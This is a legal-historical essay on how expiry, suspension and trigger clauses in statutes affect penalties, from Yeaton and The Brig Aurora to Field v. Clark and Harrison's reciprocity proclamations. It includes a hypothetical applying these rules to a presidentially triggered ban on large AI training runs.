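The leading case is *Yeaton v. United States* (1809), also reported as *The General Pinkney*. A schooner cleared from Alexandria for Cuba in August 1806 but went to a prohibited port in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Officers seized the schooner in November, and two courts ordered its forfeiture in 1807. The statute expired on April 26, 1808, while the owners' appeal to the Supreme Court was pending.

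Marshall ordered the ship returned to its owners. An appeal in an admiralty case suspended the sentence, so the Supreme Court had to consider the case as if nobody had yet decided it. The law had ended while the appeal was pending, which left no law under which to condemn the ship. After a law expires or Congress repeals it, Marshall wrote, no court can enforce a penalty for earlier violations "unless some special provision be made for that purpose by statute."

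In *The Ship Helen* (1810), the Supreme Court held that officers could not seize a ship for an old violation once the law had expired. It applied the same rule in *The Rachel*, even though the government had sold the ship and taken the money while the law was still in force.

Drafters knew how to avoid this result. Six days before Marshall's decision, Congress provided in the lapse clause of the 1809 Act that penalties already incurred would survive "as if the same had continued in full force." The 1810 Act contained a similar clause. Without such a clause, a trader who expected a ban to end soon would have had good reason to break it and drag out the case.

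But it matters whether the statute has ended or only the ban, a distinction that decided *The Reform*, a case from the end of the Civil War. An 1861 Act made trade with a state illegal once the President proclaimed that state to be in insurrection, and the trade stayed illegal "so long as such condition of hostility shall continue." In May 1862, officers seized a schooner heading for Virginia with goods that its owners said they meant to exchange for cotton seed. The fighting had ended by the time the Supreme Court heard the case, and the owners argued that the Act had ended with it.

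Justice Nathan Clifford accepted the rule in *Yeaton* but held that it did not apply. The restrictions on trade lasted only as long as the hostilities, but the Act that created them had no time limit and remained in force. Peace made trade lawful again but did not excuse anyone who had traded during the war.

In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court extended this reasoning to findings. Congress had authorized the President to stop American arms sales to the countries fighting over the Chaco region of South America. The ban ran from May 1934 to November 1935, when a second proclamation revoked the first. The defendants, accused of selling arms during that period, argued that the revocation had ended the law and that Congress had included no clause to preserve penalties for earlier violations. The Court answered that the law had been "dormant" before the first proclamation, that the second merely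 removed the conditions for applying it in the future, and that only Congress could end it. It added that the case would have been different if the law had expired when the President revoked the proclamation.

Today, a general saving statute covers most of that gap. Section 109 of Title 1 of the United States Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities*, provides that repealing a statute does not release any penalty, forfeiture or liability already incurred under it, unless the repealing Act expressly provides for it. A second sentence applies the same rule to "the expiration of a temporary statute," so the owners of the *General Pinkney* would lose under a modern statute.

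Section 109 does not mention suspension. A clause that pauses a ban after a finding is neither a repeal nor, ordinarily, the expiry of a temporary statute, so a prosecutor could not rely on the section's words alone. The prosecutor would rarely need section 109, however, because under *The Reform* and *Curtiss-Wright* a suspended ban still rests on a statute that remains in force, and penalties for violations committed before the suspension survive. The Court took a similar approach to regulations in *United States v. Hark* (1944), holding that revoking a wartime price regulation did not bar prosecution for earlier violations.

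The doubtful case is a lapse clause under which the whole Act "shall expire" when an official makes a finding. That looks like the expiry of a temporary statute, but a defendant could argue that an Act with no end date was never temporary. Congress can avoid the argument by adding a sentence that preserves penalties for earlier violations, as it did in 1809.

### A 120-day training run

The same rules are awkward to apply to AI because a training run, the long computation that produces a model, can begin under one rule and end under another, as a voyage can. Suppose Congress provides that "while a finding under this Act is in force, no person may conduct a training run" above a stated size, and that the ban starts when the President finds that certain other countries have stopped such runs.

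A developer begins a 120-day run on March 1, 2027, and expects to finish on June 28. The President signs the finding on Thursday, April 29, and officials file it for public inspection on Monday, May 3.

| Dates in 2027 | Days of the run | Position if the ban starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 – April 28 | 1–59 | Lawful, and stays lawful |
| April 29 – May 2 | 60–63 | Banned on *Lapeyre*'s reasoning, but not enforceable against a developer who does not know of the finding |
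| May 3 – June 28 | 64–120 | Banned for everyone |

The gap over the weekend probably would not help a large developer, which would hear of such a finding within hours and so have actual knowledge of it. The developer would have to stop its training run about halfway through. Its loss would be less complete than Burnside's, because developers save partly trained models as they go and could resume if the ban ended. The wording above bans only the run, so the developer could also keep the unfinished model.

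A thirty-day delay, like the one in the Norland Act, would still leave the last 31 days of the run illegal, because the ban would begin on May 29. A delay of 120 days would let every run of that length finish, including one that began on the day of the finding. Congress could instead exempt runs already under way, much as it protected American ships in March 1811 that had left British ports before the deadline. But a run begun on April 28 could then continue until August 25, almost four months after the other countries had stopped, and their governments might see that as bad faith. Developers who expected a finding would also have a reason to start early and plan longer runs, so the exemption would need to limit the size of the runs it covers.

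Which act the statute prohibits matters as much as the delay. In 1811, the offense was importing, which a ship completed on arrival, so a lawful departure did not save the *Aurora*'s cargo. A ban on starting a training run would not apply to a developer who had started before the finding, but a ban on conducting one would require that developer to stop. A ban on releasing a newly trained model could apply even to a developer who had finished training before the finding.

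Suppose the ban has a lapse clause, which suspends it if the President finds that another country has resumed training. One developer ignores the ban and starts a 120-day run on September 1, 2027. On October 29, the President proclaims that a foreign government has resumed training. The run is lawful from that day, but the first 58 days of training remain an offense, which the government could still prosecute in 2028. If the Act also forfeited any model trained in violation of the ban, the developer and the government would have to fight over whether that included a model trained partly before and partly after the suspension, unless the drafters had settled the point in advance.

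A second developer obeys the ban until the President suspends it, then starts its run on October 29, planning to finish on February 25, 2028. On December 1, officials discover that they misread the evidence and that the foreign data center was doing something else. If Congress gave the President only a power to suspend the ban, as in 1809, *The Orono* suggests that the President cannot restore it. The second developer may then finish, as may anyone else who starts before Congress passes a new law. If the Act includes an express power to restore the ban, the developer has to stop on December 1, but its first 33 days remain lawful because the mistaken finding was valid until it was withdrawn.

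Even an express power to restore the ban could not undo training runs that finished while it was suspended. Developers would have the models and might have released them, just as American produce was already at sea in 1809 when Madison tried to close the ports again. If the ban is meant to prevent models that nobody can recall, this is a reason to require stronger evidence for suspending it than for starting it. Starting it by mistake has its own drawbacks, including the risk that American developers stop while a foreign government that promised to stop carries on. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the President to find that the other country has stopped, based on evidence beyond that country's own announcement, and by saying who may withdraw the finding if the evidence changes.

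## How did Congress and the states use such triggers before 1890?

Congress began making trade rules depend on later events in 1794 and continued into the 1880s, despite Madison's two doubtful findings. The statutes differed greatly in how much discretion they gave the President. Some required him only to report that a foreign government had repealed a law, while others let him close every American port, or reopen trade with France, simply because he thought it wise.

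Most of the examples below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Field v. Clark* (1892), where Justice John Marshall Harlan collected them to defend a disputed tariff clause. The table leaves out the Non-Intercourse laws of 1809 and 1810 and adds an 1823 Act that Harlan did not use. "None listed" means Harlan named no proclamation, though a President may have issued one.

| What the President had to decide | Statute | Trigger | Effect | Proclamations |
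|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Plaster of Paris, 1817 | A country "shall discontinue" its export rules | Import ban ends for that country | Monroe, for Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, 1818 |
| A fact | British colonial ports, 1823 | Britain prohibits the trade by statute or Order in Council | Older American shipping restrictions revive | J. Q. Adams, 1827 |
| A fact | Discriminating duties, 1815 | President "satisfied" that a country has abolished its duties | Matching American duties end | Monroe, for five states, 1818–1821 |
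| A fact | Discriminating duties, 1824 and 1828 | "Satisfactory evidence" from a government that it levies none | American duties stop while the exemption lasts | Nineteen by nine Presidents, 1828–1880, then Cuba and Puerto Rico |
| A fact | Tonnage duties, 1884 | What a foreign port charges American ships | American duty falls to match | Arthur and Cleveland, port by port |
| A judgment | France, 1798 | France "shall clearly disavow" its attacks on American ships and refrain from them | Trade ban ends | None listed |
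| A judgment | Cattle disease, 1866 | Imports possible "without danger" of spreading disease | Import ban ends | None listed |
| A judgment | Courts in Egypt and Turkey, 1874 | New courts "likely to secure" impartial justice for Americans | American consuls stop trying cases there | Grant, for Egypt, 1876 |
| What would be wise | Embargo, 1794 | "whenever in his opinion the public safety shall so require" | Ships may not leave port | None listed |
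| What would be wise | France, 1799 | "expedient and consistent with the interest of the United States" | Trade ban lifted or restored | John Adams, for ports in Saint-Domingue, 1799 and 1800 |
| What would be wise | Non-importation, 1806 | "if in his judgment the public interest should require it" | Ban on many British goods stays suspended | None listed |

### Facts, forecasts and free choice

The plaster law left very little to the President. New Brunswick and Nova Scotia, then British provinces, exported gypsum, which is used to make plaster. According to a history on the website Electric Canadian, they passed laws meant to give their own shipowners the trade to American ports. Congress retaliated in March 1817 by banning foreign ships from bringing in plaster from any country that did not let American ships carry it. Violators forfeited the plaster, the ship and the rest of the cargo.

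This ban took effect without anyone having to make a finding. Congress described the countries it covered, and customs officers could work out which ones fit the description. The President's only role was to end the ban if a country dropped its rules. In *Proclamation 24*, Monroe relied on a proclamation by New Brunswick's lieutenant governor, which the British envoy had passed to Washington. For Nova Scotia, he had the text of the repealing Act. Both were public documents, so a merchant who doubted Monroe could have looked them up.

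The 1823 Act used an equally public event to start a restriction. It opened American ports to British ships from certain colonies, but if Britain closed those colonies to American ships and the President proclaimed it, the opening would end and older restrictions "shall revive." This is the closest later parallel to the statute in *The Brig Aurora*. On March 17, 1827, President Adams proclaimed that Britain had closed most of the colonial ports from December 1, 1826 (*Proclamations issued by the President*). Under the Act, the restrictions would run from the date of the British measure, "proclamation to that effect having been made." Read literally, those words could have applied to ships that arrived that winter, before Adams's proclamation.

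The duties laws concerned the extra charges that many countries imposed on foreign ships and their cargo. Congress offered to drop the American charges for any country that dropped its own. In 1884, it let the amount vary with the foreign charge. The President was to suspend whatever part of the American tonnage duty, a charge based on a ship's size, exceeded what the foreign port charged American ships. President Arthur found in *Proclamation 263* that Ontario, Montserrat and several other places charged nothing, so ships from there owed nothing under the statute's formula, which left him no choice about the rate.

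For the middle group, officials had to do more than read a foreign statute. In 1798, during an undeclared naval conflict, France had to disavow its attacks and be "found to refrain" from them, so the President had to decide how many further incidents were consistent with good faith. The cattle law required a forecast about disease. Under that law, the Treasury Secretary could lift the ban for one country at a time, and the President could end it altogether.

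In 1799, less than eight months after the 1798 Act, Congress passed another that dropped the condition about French conduct. The President could now lift the ban for all of France or for a single "island, port, or place," and could restore it, as the national interest required. Such a power can help in negotiation, because the President can reward one colony or respond to a partial concession. But merchants could not tell from the 1799 Act what event, if any, would reopen trade. The 1794 embargo power gave the President even more discretion, because Congress also let him write the regulations.

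### Proof, time limits and the return of a ban

Congress varied the standard of proof but never defined it closely. The President had to be "well ascertained" of French conduct in 1798 and "satisfied" about foreign duties in 1815. The 1824 Act required "satisfactory evidence" and specified that it come from the foreign government, which had an obvious interest in supplying it.

Under the 1815 Act, Monroe accepted a promise in place of completed action. In 1821 Oldenburg, a small German state, told him that it would abolish its discriminating duties once its duke had official word that the United States had done the same. Monroe treated this as satisfactory proof that Oldenburg had abolished them. Madison had accepted a similar promise in the Cadore letter, with far more at stake. When each government will act only after the other, a trigger that requires completed action can leave both waiting,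 and Monroe solved this problem by acting first.

The 1815 Act repealed the American duties for a qualifying country without requiring that country to keep its own exemption in place, so a government could have obtained the repeal and then brought its own duties back. The 1824 Act reduced this risk by providing that American relief would last as long as the foreign exemption lasted, "and no longer."

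In 1799, Congress handled the same risk by expressly allowing the President to restore the ban. The 1809 Act had no such clause, and since Congress already had a model for one, the omission may have been deliberate.

Some of these laws also had time limits. The plaster ban would have ended after five years whatever the provinces did. The President could use the 1794 embargo power only while Congress was out of session and for a limited period, and under the 1806 Act he could not extend the suspension past the second Monday of December 1807. Both presidential powers were very broad, but Congress would soon be back to reconsider them.

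### Cuba and Puerto Rico, 1884–1886

The 1824 formula went through a full cycle over the shipping duties of two Spanish colonies. By then it was section 4228 of the Revised Statutes, the government's compilation of federal law, and required "satisfactory proof."

American and Spanish officials signed an agreement in Madrid on February 13, 1884. The next day, President Arthur announced in *Proclamation 258* that he had satisfactory evidence that Spain had abolished its extra customs duty on American goods entering Cuba and Puerto Rico, effective March 1. He suspended, from that date, the American duties on the islands' goods carried in Spanish ships "so long as" the exemption continued.

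Arthur relied on a promise about the following month, and it covered less than the statute required. Under section 4228, a country had to stop discriminating against American ships and all their cargo, including goods from other countries, but Arthur's finding covered only goods from the United States.

Cleveland withdrew the relief in *Proclamation 276* on October 13, 1886. He had received proof that Spain had never fully removed the discrimination and still charged more for some cargoes in American ships than in Spanish ones. He did not name the source of the proof. The American duties would return on October 25, which gave traders twelve days' notice.

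Section 4228 did not mention revocation, but Cleveland could rely on the words "and no longer," because Congress had provided that the relief would end with the exemption. If Spain had never met the condition, however, those words might also have meant that importers had owed the American duties since March 1884. Cleveland did not demand those duties in his proclamation. By setting a future date, he treated Arthur's finding as valid until he withdrew it, much as Story had treated Madison's first proclamation in *The Orono*.

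The American duties had been back for two days when Spain signed a new agreement in Washington on October 27. Cleveland suspended them again that day in *Proclamation 277*, this time in terms that followed the statute and covered cargoes from any foreign country. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but Cleveland's proof was again a memorandum signed by the Spanish government, which stood to benefit.

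That was tolerable for harbor charges. An American captain who paid too much in Havana had a receipt and a reason to complain, so officials in Washington were likely to learn of a broken promise, even if it took two and a half years.

### Laws that waited for a vote

While Congress was writing these trade laws, state judges were arguing about laws that took effect only if voters approved them. Legislatures had begun to pass such laws, often on whether to license the sale of alcohol. Both sides agreed that a legislature could pass a conditional law but could not delegate its power. They disagreed about whether requiring a vote merely set a condition or delegated legislative power to the voters.

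Delaware's highest court took the stricter view in *Rice v. Foster* (1847), which Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) reprint in part. The rent on a tavern depended on whether the tenant could get a liquor license. A new law let each county vote on licenses, the tavern's county voted against them, and the tenant paid the lower rent. The landlord sued, and the court unanimously held the law invalid. Chief Justice Booth's opinion is partly a tirade against democracy, but he also argued that the constitution gave lawmaking to two houses that had to act separately and gave the people no veto over the result.

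Justice Harrington was more precise about which conditions were proper. A legislature could build a bridge if local people helped pay for it, or give money to a school district that raised a matching sum, even if the district decided by majority vote. But it could not create a crime on condition that the governor assented, because that would be a "naked veto power." Harrington saw no difference in principle between one person's assent and a county's.

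New York's legislature made the problem worse with the wording of its 1849 referendum on a free schools act, which asked voters to decide "whether this act shall or shall not become a law." In *Barto v. Himrod* (1853), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals first found a practical defect. The legislature had told local inspectors to count the ballots but had authorized nobody to certify the statewide result, so there was no official proof that the condition had been met. Congress had left a similar gap in its 1810 Act.

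The court then required the triggering event to be one that, in the legislature's judgment, "affects the question of the expediency of the law," meaning whether the law is a good idea. A vote did not qualify, because the election did not change whether free schools were wise. The voters had only answered the question the legislature was supposed to answer. The court added that nobody would defend a law that took effect if the attorney general, or the Catholic archbishop, certified that it should.

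Ohio's supreme court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. The legislature had authorized the commissioners of Clinton County to buy stock in a railroad if the county's voters approved. The voters did, but the commissioners refused to issue the bonds, and the railroad sued. Justice Ranney held that the law was "perfect, final, and decisive in all its parts" when it passed, even if nobody ever used it. Many other statutes likewise allowed a county to build a poorhouse without requiring it to. He distinguished the power to make a law, which includes discretion over what it will be, from discretion over carrying it out. Gillman and colleagues note that millions of dollars in bonds issued under similar statutes depended on the ruling.

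Pennsylvania's supreme court extended the reasoning to liquor in *Commonwealth ex rel. McClain v. Locke* (1873), usually called *Locke's Appeal*, although banning a trade is harder to describe as carrying out a law than buying railroad stock is. An 1871 Act let one Philadelphia ward vote every three years on whether to allow liquor licenses, and made selling without one a crime. Agnew treated the result as a fact about public opinion, to which the legislature had already attached a consequence. In his words, "the vote sprang from the law." Agnew thought voters who decided that a neighborhood needed no more taverns were not making law, just as a judge who refused a license for that reason was not.

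Two judges dissented. Chief Justice Read objected that people voting in secret, without debate, could now add crimes to the criminal code, and asked why the legislature could not leave the choice to a single voter. He also feared that Philadelphia would have to toast the centennial of independence without alcohol. Judge Sharswood asked whether a county could vote on punishing murder with death. He accepted votes on where to put a courthouse, which he considered administration, but not votes on what to prohibit.

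Agnew had the stronger argument on the narrow question of alcohol. Popular support does affect whether prohibition works, and Read himself gave evidence of this when he cited a report that some 2,000 places in Boston sold liquor despite a statewide ban. But Agnew's theory is hard to limit. If an opinion about whether a law is desirable counts as a fact, then so does a President's opinion, and almost any delegation becomes contingent legislation as long as the legislature specifies the consequence.

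New York's test is more useful for sorting the federal statutes. The shipping laws pass easily, because a foreign port's charges affect whether the matching American charge is worthwhile. The 1794 and 1799 Acts do much worse, because Congress left the President to judge whether an embargo or a trade ban was wise, which is close to what the archbishop was asked to decide.

*The Constitutionality Of Referendum Laws*, a treatise note on Chest of Books, reports that after *Rice*, courts generally struck down statewide laws that depended on a popular vote but were more lenient on matters of local government. Local votes on alcohol eventually became routine, and when Utah's supreme court upheld one in *State v. Briggs* (reprinted by Oxford University Press), it considered their validity settled.

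### What the practice can prove

The federal record is good evidence that Congress and successive Presidents thought triggers lawful, but weaker evidence of how much discretion the Constitution allows. Mortenson and Bagley found no nondelegation objection to the early laws that let a President impose embargoes, and they treat that silence as evidence that no nondelegation doctrine existed. But members of Congress who believed in such a doctrine might have kept quiet because they thought foreign trade was a special case, or because they wanted an embargo. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Gorsuch cited the 1815 and 1824 Acts as examples of fact-finding, while Thomas cited them as broad grants of power.

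The examples are also less varied than one might expect from their number. The Acts of 1815, 1824, 1828 and 1830 are versions of one shipping policy and account for most of the proclamations.

Few of these laws ever reached a court. Justice Lamar pointed out in 1892 that the Supreme Court had reviewed only the Non-Intercourse laws. This is partly because most of the triggers lifted a ban or a charge, and importers had no reason to sue over a duty they no longer had to pay. The people most likely to object, such as American shipowners who lost an advantage over foreign rivals, would have had trouble finding a legal claim. The practice therefore supports lapse clauses more than start clauses. Besides the 1810 law, the main federal examples of start clauses are the 1794 embargo power and the 1823 Act.

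Almost none of the federal statutes regulated conduct inside the country, either. The 1874 law on consular courts did not concern trade, but it applied only to Americans abroad. The Civil War ban on trading with rebel states did cover domestic conduct, but it depended on an insurrection rather than on a foreign government. The state liquor laws are the nearest examples of a peacetime law that made ordinary work within the country a crime once a trigger occurred. Their trigger was an election, and the judges who reviewed them under state constitutions disagreed.

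## What did Field v. Clark decide, and why did two justices object?

Between 1813 and 1891, the Supreme Court never had to decide how much judgment Congress may leave to a President who makes a finding. The question came up when merchants who had imported lace, dress goods and cotton cloth sought a refund of some of their customs duties. In *Field v. Clark*, decided on February 29, 1892, all eight justices then on the Court ruled against the merchants. Six also upheld a clause that let the President end the free entry of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose tariffs he considered unfair. The other two thought the clause unconstitutional.

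### Free coffee, on a condition

The clause was section 3 of the Tariff Act of October 1, 1890, known as the McKinley Tariff. The Act raised duties on many manufactured goods but admitted molasses, coffee, tea, raw hides and most sugar duty-free. Some of these goods had entered free for years. Meardon (2013) explains in *The (Far) Backstory of the U.S.-Colombia Free Trade Agreement* that supporters of high tariffs had dropped the duties on coffee and similar goods to give voters a "free breakfast table" and weaken the demand for lower tariffs generally.

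That left American negotiators with little to offer, since a country that already sold its coffee duty-free had no reason to lower its own tariff in return. Treaties were also slow. One that changed tariff rates needed the approval of the House as well as the Senate, and Hawaii's was the only new reciprocity treaty attempted in the 1870s and 1880s that became law. James G. Blaine, the Secretary of State, wanted to avoid the "delay and uncertainty" of treaties by letting the President open American ports to countries that opened theirs. Congress instead let the goods in duty-free from everywhere and gave the President the power to withdraw that privilege.

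From January 1, 1892, the President had to consider whether any country that produced one of the five goods charged duties on American products that "he may deem to be reciprocally unequal and unreasonable," given that the United States let in that country's five goods free. If he was satisfied that it did, he had the power, "and it shall be his duty," to suspend free entry for that country by proclamation, "for such time as he shall deem just." During the suspension, importers would pay three cents a pound on coffee, ten cents on tea, and one and a half cents on hides. They would pay four cents a gallon on most molasses, and between seven-tenths of a cent and two cents a pound on sugar, depending on its color and purity.

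Congress had therefore set the duties to a fraction of a cent but defined the trigger only loosely. Section 3 resembles the version of the Norland Act that depends on whether Norland treats American shipping "unfairly," except that the Norland ban had an end date.

### Lace importers and a coffee clause

Marshall Field & Co. sued John M. Clark, the collector of customs at Chicago, over duties on woolen dress goods, woolen clothing and silk embroideries. Two other firms sued in New York over laces and colored cotton cloth. None of them had paid a duty under section 3. They argued that the whole 1890 Act was void, so that the lower rates of the 1883 tariff still applied and the government owed them the difference.

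They claimed that the copy the President signed lacked a section on tobacco taxes that both houses had passed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a bill signed by both presiding officers and the President is conclusive proof of what Congress passed. They also attacked the Act's bounties, payments of up to two cents a pound to American sugar producers. Finally, they argued that section 3 delegated Congress's power to tax.

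The lawyers argued the case between November 30 and December 2, 1891, a month before the President could use section 3. When the Court ruled, the President still had not suspended free entry for any country. The justices had only the wording of the section to consider, with no foreign tariff to compare and no finding to examine.

W. Wickham Smith, who represented the lace importers, said the President would decide which countries' goods were charged duty, when the duty started and how long it lasted, while Congress had decided only the amount. Smith was willing to assume that a law may take effect on a future event. But he said that an event is a fact anybody can check, whereas the fairness of a foreign tariff is a matter of judgment that belongs to the legislature.

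Smith then had to explain away *The Brig Aurora*. He pointed out, fairly, that Johnson had stated a conclusion without giving reasons. He also contrasted Madison's authority, which he called "almost a war power," with section 3's power to tax in peacetime. But he admitted that deciding whether a European government had changed its edicts enough "involved a certain amount of judgment." This admission damaged his theory, because if Congress could leave some judgment to Madison, Smith needed to say how much was too much, and his rule about events did not help him do that.

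### How Harlan upheld the section

Justice John Marshall Harlan started with *The Brig Aurora*. He said it had decided that Congress could make a law's revival depend on a proclamation showing that the President had ascertained a fact. Johnson had not written that, and Harlan in effect treated the winning lawyer's argument as the Court's reasoning. He added that the same principle must apply when a President's finding suspends a law, which was what section 3 required.

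Harlan also thought that so many statutes, passed over almost a century since 1794, deserved "great weight," and that even without *The Brig Aurora* the Court should not reject them unless they clearly conflicted with the Constitution. He conceded that some were better precedents than others, but all of them showed that Congress had often thought it desirable to "invest the President with large discretion" in carrying out laws on foreign trade. If the importers were right about section 3, he warned, Congress had also acted unlawfully when it gave Washington the embargo power and John Adams control over trade with France.

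Harlan agreed with the importers that Congress cannot delegate legislative power to the President, calling this "a principle universally recognized as vital" to the system of government. But he denied that section 3 delegated such power, because Congress itself had decided that free entry should end for any country that imposed unequal and unreasonable duties, and had set the rates that would then apply.

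Harlan read the words "he may deem" as a reference to fact-finding, although they seemed to make everything depend on the President's opinion. He described the duties in question as those that the President "deemed, that is, which he found to be," unequal and unreasonable. Harlan accepted that the President would have to study other countries' trade rules and "form a judgment" about their effect on American products, but in the next sentence he called the result a fact.

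Harlan also argued that section 3 required the President to issue the proclamation once he had ascertained the fact, so the President was carrying out Congress's decision rather than making his own. Harlan conceded that the President could still choose how long a suspension lasted, but said that duration concerned only the enforcement of a policy Congress had already set. He also quoted state judges in support, including Ranney's distinction between making a law and carrying it out, and a Pennsylvania court's remark that "half the statutes on our books" depend on someone deciding whether the occasion for using them has come.

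Harlan's historical argument fits poorly with his reading of section 3. He relies on older statutes that gave Presidents a great deal of discretion, but insists that section 3 gives the President almost none. If the older statutes show what the Constitution permits, he did not need to treat "unreasonable" as a question of fact. But if a President may only find facts, the 1794 embargo power was invalid and should not count as precedent. Lawyers on both sides of later delegation disputes have therefore been able to quote him.

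### Lamar's objection

Justice Lucius Lamar wrote separately, joined by Chief Justice Melville Fuller. He accepted Harlan's general rule and did not dispute *The Brig Aurora*. The statutes of 1809 and 1810 were "purely contingent," he wrote, because they named a future event, directed the President to determine whether it had happened and prescribed what would follow. Whether or not the event happened, keeping or lifting the restrictions would carry out Congress's own will.

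Section 3 went further by letting the President decide both whether another country's tariff was unequal and unreasonable and how long to tax its goods. Lamar noted that the phrase "agricultural or other products" covered American manufactures and minerals as well as crops. A President applying it had to evaluate a foreign government's whole revenue policy toward the United States. Lamar also thought that earlier statutes the Court had never reviewed could not outweigh a clear constitutional principle.

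Lamar exaggerated when he wrote that section 3 gave the President "the power to regulate our commerce" with every country that produced the five goods. Congress had fixed the rates and the list of goods, so a President who disliked Venezuela's tariff could not charge four cents on its coffee or tax its cocoa. Harlan's argument about rates was stronger, and an importer could work out the most that a suspension would cost.

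Harlan barely answered the objection about duration. A coffee duty that lasts one harvest is a different trade policy from one that lasts ten years. Congress could have removed the President's choice over duration, as it had in the 1824 shipping law. Instead, section 3 let a President restore free entry while the offending foreign tariff was still in force, if he thought that just. Harlan also claimed that Congress had left nothing about the law's "just operation" to the President, although section 3 used the word "just" to describe how long a suspension should last.

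A better defense was that Congress had said it was acting "with a view to secure reciprocal trade," so a just period could mean however long it took to obtain fair terms. That argument relies on the guidance Congress gave, as the Court's test has since 1928, and does not require denying that the President had a choice.

Whether "unreasonable" describes a fact is a harder question. "Unequal" comes closer, because anyone can compare two tariff schedules. But the United States now charged nothing on most of the listed goods, so a country that taxed any American product at all was, arithmetically, treating the United States unequally. Since almost every government taxed some imports, the choice of which countries to penalize depended almost entirely on whether their duties were "unreasonable."

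Harlan's usage had some basis, since juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and lawyers call the answer a finding of fact. But jurors can compare the driver with other drivers, and they hear evidence from both sides. Congress gave the President no such standard. It did not say how high a duty could be before it became unreasonable, whether a poor government might tax imports because it needed the money, or whether a country could defend itself by showing that it charged everyone the same. Colombia's minister in Washington raised the last two points by the end of the month of the ruling.

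### Why the importers lost anyway

Lamar and Fuller voted against the importers because of severability, the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. Striking down section 3 alone would have helped a merchant who had paid a coffee duty under it, but the lace importers needed the court to strike down the entire Act.

In discussing the sugar bounties, Harlan said that an invalid part voids a whole act only if it is "evident" that the legislature would not have passed the rest without it. Smith had some evidence for that. The Senate added section 3 to the bill, the House refused to accept it, and the Senate insisted until a conference committee kept it with a change of date. Smith concluded that Congress had refused to pass the Act without section 3. But the House had already passed the bill without it, so his evidence showed at most that the Senate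 wanted it.

Lamar said in one sentence that section 3 was not essential enough to invalidate the rest of the act. Harlan agreed that the duties would probably survive, but did not discuss the question further. He said more about the bounties. They had no legal connection with the import duties, and he thought a court should avoid voiding a general revenue law over one bad part whenever it could, because doing so would throw the government's finances into confusion. He therefore declined to decide whether the bounties were constitutional.

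He could have disposed of section 3 in the same way. Lamar's vote shows that the importers would have lost whatever the Court thought about delegation, so the most famous part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the result. It still counts as a considered ruling, since both sides had argued the point and the Court answered it expressly. But the only people who argued against section 3 were merchants who had lost no money because of it.

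Nobody asked the Court a closer question about severability, namely what would happen to free coffee if section 3 were struck down. Coffee would presumably have stayed duty-free, but from every country, no matter what that country charged on American flour. Blaine had wanted concessions in return for free entry, and the Senate had fought for a way to demand them. A court that strikes out a trigger can therefore leave in place a workable rule that the legislature would never have passed.

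### How Harrison used the section

Lamar's second constitutional objection was that section 3 gave the President power over matters that belonged to the treaty process, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Harlan replied in one sentence that what he had said about legislative power applied equally to treaties. Judged by the text alone, this was a fair answer, because section 3 does not mention agreements. It directs the President to examine a tariff and, if he finds it unequal and unreasonable, to issue a proclamation.

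By then, President Benjamin Harrison was already using it to make agreements. *Proclamation 308* announced an arrangement with Spain for Cuba and Puerto Rico in July 1891, and the *Proclamations v27 List* dates others with Germany and Nicaragua to February 1 and March 12, 1892. These proclamations did not change American duties. In May 1892, *Proclamation 330* published Guatemala's concessions simply "for the information of the citizens of the United States." American exporters learned which of their goods could enter Guatemala free, and Guatemala kept the free entry to the United States that it already had.

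Blaine openly backed his offers with a threat. On January 7, 1892, he told Venezuela's minister in *Mr. Blaine to Señor Bolet-Peraza* that the President "deems" Venezuelan duties unequal and unreasonable, and would suspend free entry on March 15 unless the two governments reached "some satisfactory commercial arrangement" or Venezuela removed the problem itself. The minister thought he was being invited to negotiate. Four days later, in *Señor Bolet Peraza to Mr. Blaine*, he described section 3 as authorizing the President to conclude "treaties of reciprocity."

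The arrangements were weaker than treaties. The statistician Worthington Ford, in *Reciprocity Under the Tariff Act of 1890* (1893), noted that either country's legislature could end one by passing a law, and that the United States gave its partners only what Congress had already granted. That supports Harlan on the treaty power, but the January letter counts strongly against his account of the finding. Harrison had already deemed the duties unreasonable, which on Harlan's reading obliged him to issue the proclamation, but he held it back for almost ten weeks to see what concessions he could get.

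Harrison issued three proclamations on March 15, two weeks after the ruling, against Venezuela, Haiti and Colombia. In the first, *Proclamation 322*, he wrote "I find the fact to be" that Venezuela's duties were ones he deemed unequal and unreasonable, but he didn't identify any of those duties. His wording suggests that someone had read Harlan's opinion. For Haiti, *A proclamation suspending the free admission into the United States of sugar* used the same words with the name changed. The Senate had to ask for the details, and on April 1 Harrison's *Special Message* forwarded figures on what Venezuela and Colombia actually charged.

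Harrison limited the duration of the suspensions more than section 3 required. Under the Venezuelan and Haitian proclamations, each suspension would last until the country removed its duties and he gave public notice. Importers had to pay the new American duties from the day he signed.

Colombia contested the finding. Its minister, José Marcelino Hurtado, pointed out that his country charged the same duties on American goods as on British, French and Spanish goods, admitted manufactures of wood, iron and steel free, and taxed other imports because it needed the revenue. The State Department cared more about whether he would bargain. Just before the deadline, Acting Secretary of State Wharton complained in *Mr. Wharton to Señor Hurtado* that Hurtado had never made a usable proposal. He promised that if they agreed on one, the President would suspend the effects of section 3 while Colombia's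 Congress considered it, so the American penalty would have stopped before Colombia had changed any of its duties.

Hurtado next asked why Argentina, Uruguay, Mexico, Chile, Peru and the Dutch colonies in the Caribbean still had free entry, although none had signed an arrangement either. An 1846 treaty promised Colombia any favor freely granted to other nations. Blaine replied, in a letter Meardon quotes, that the talks with those countries had not had "the same unsatisfactory results" as the talks with Colombia. Blaine's successor, John W. Foster, told Hurtado that the tone of his protest was an obstacle to a settlement.

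In his reply, Blaine came close to admitting that the finding depended on how a government had behaved in negotiations. Congress may have wanted this, since it had passed section 3 to obtain better terms for American exports, and a threat is of little use if the President has to carry it out against every country at once. But a President who spares one country and penalizes another because of how talks are going is doing more than ascertaining a fact, so the record supports Lamar on this point.

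The treaty did not help Colombia in American courts, because there a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. But as Ford pointed out, Congress could not release the United States from its promise to another country. Colombian officials kept up the argument, and the State Department's *Import duties on certain products of Colombia, Haiti, and Venezuela* lists their letters up to October 31, 1893.

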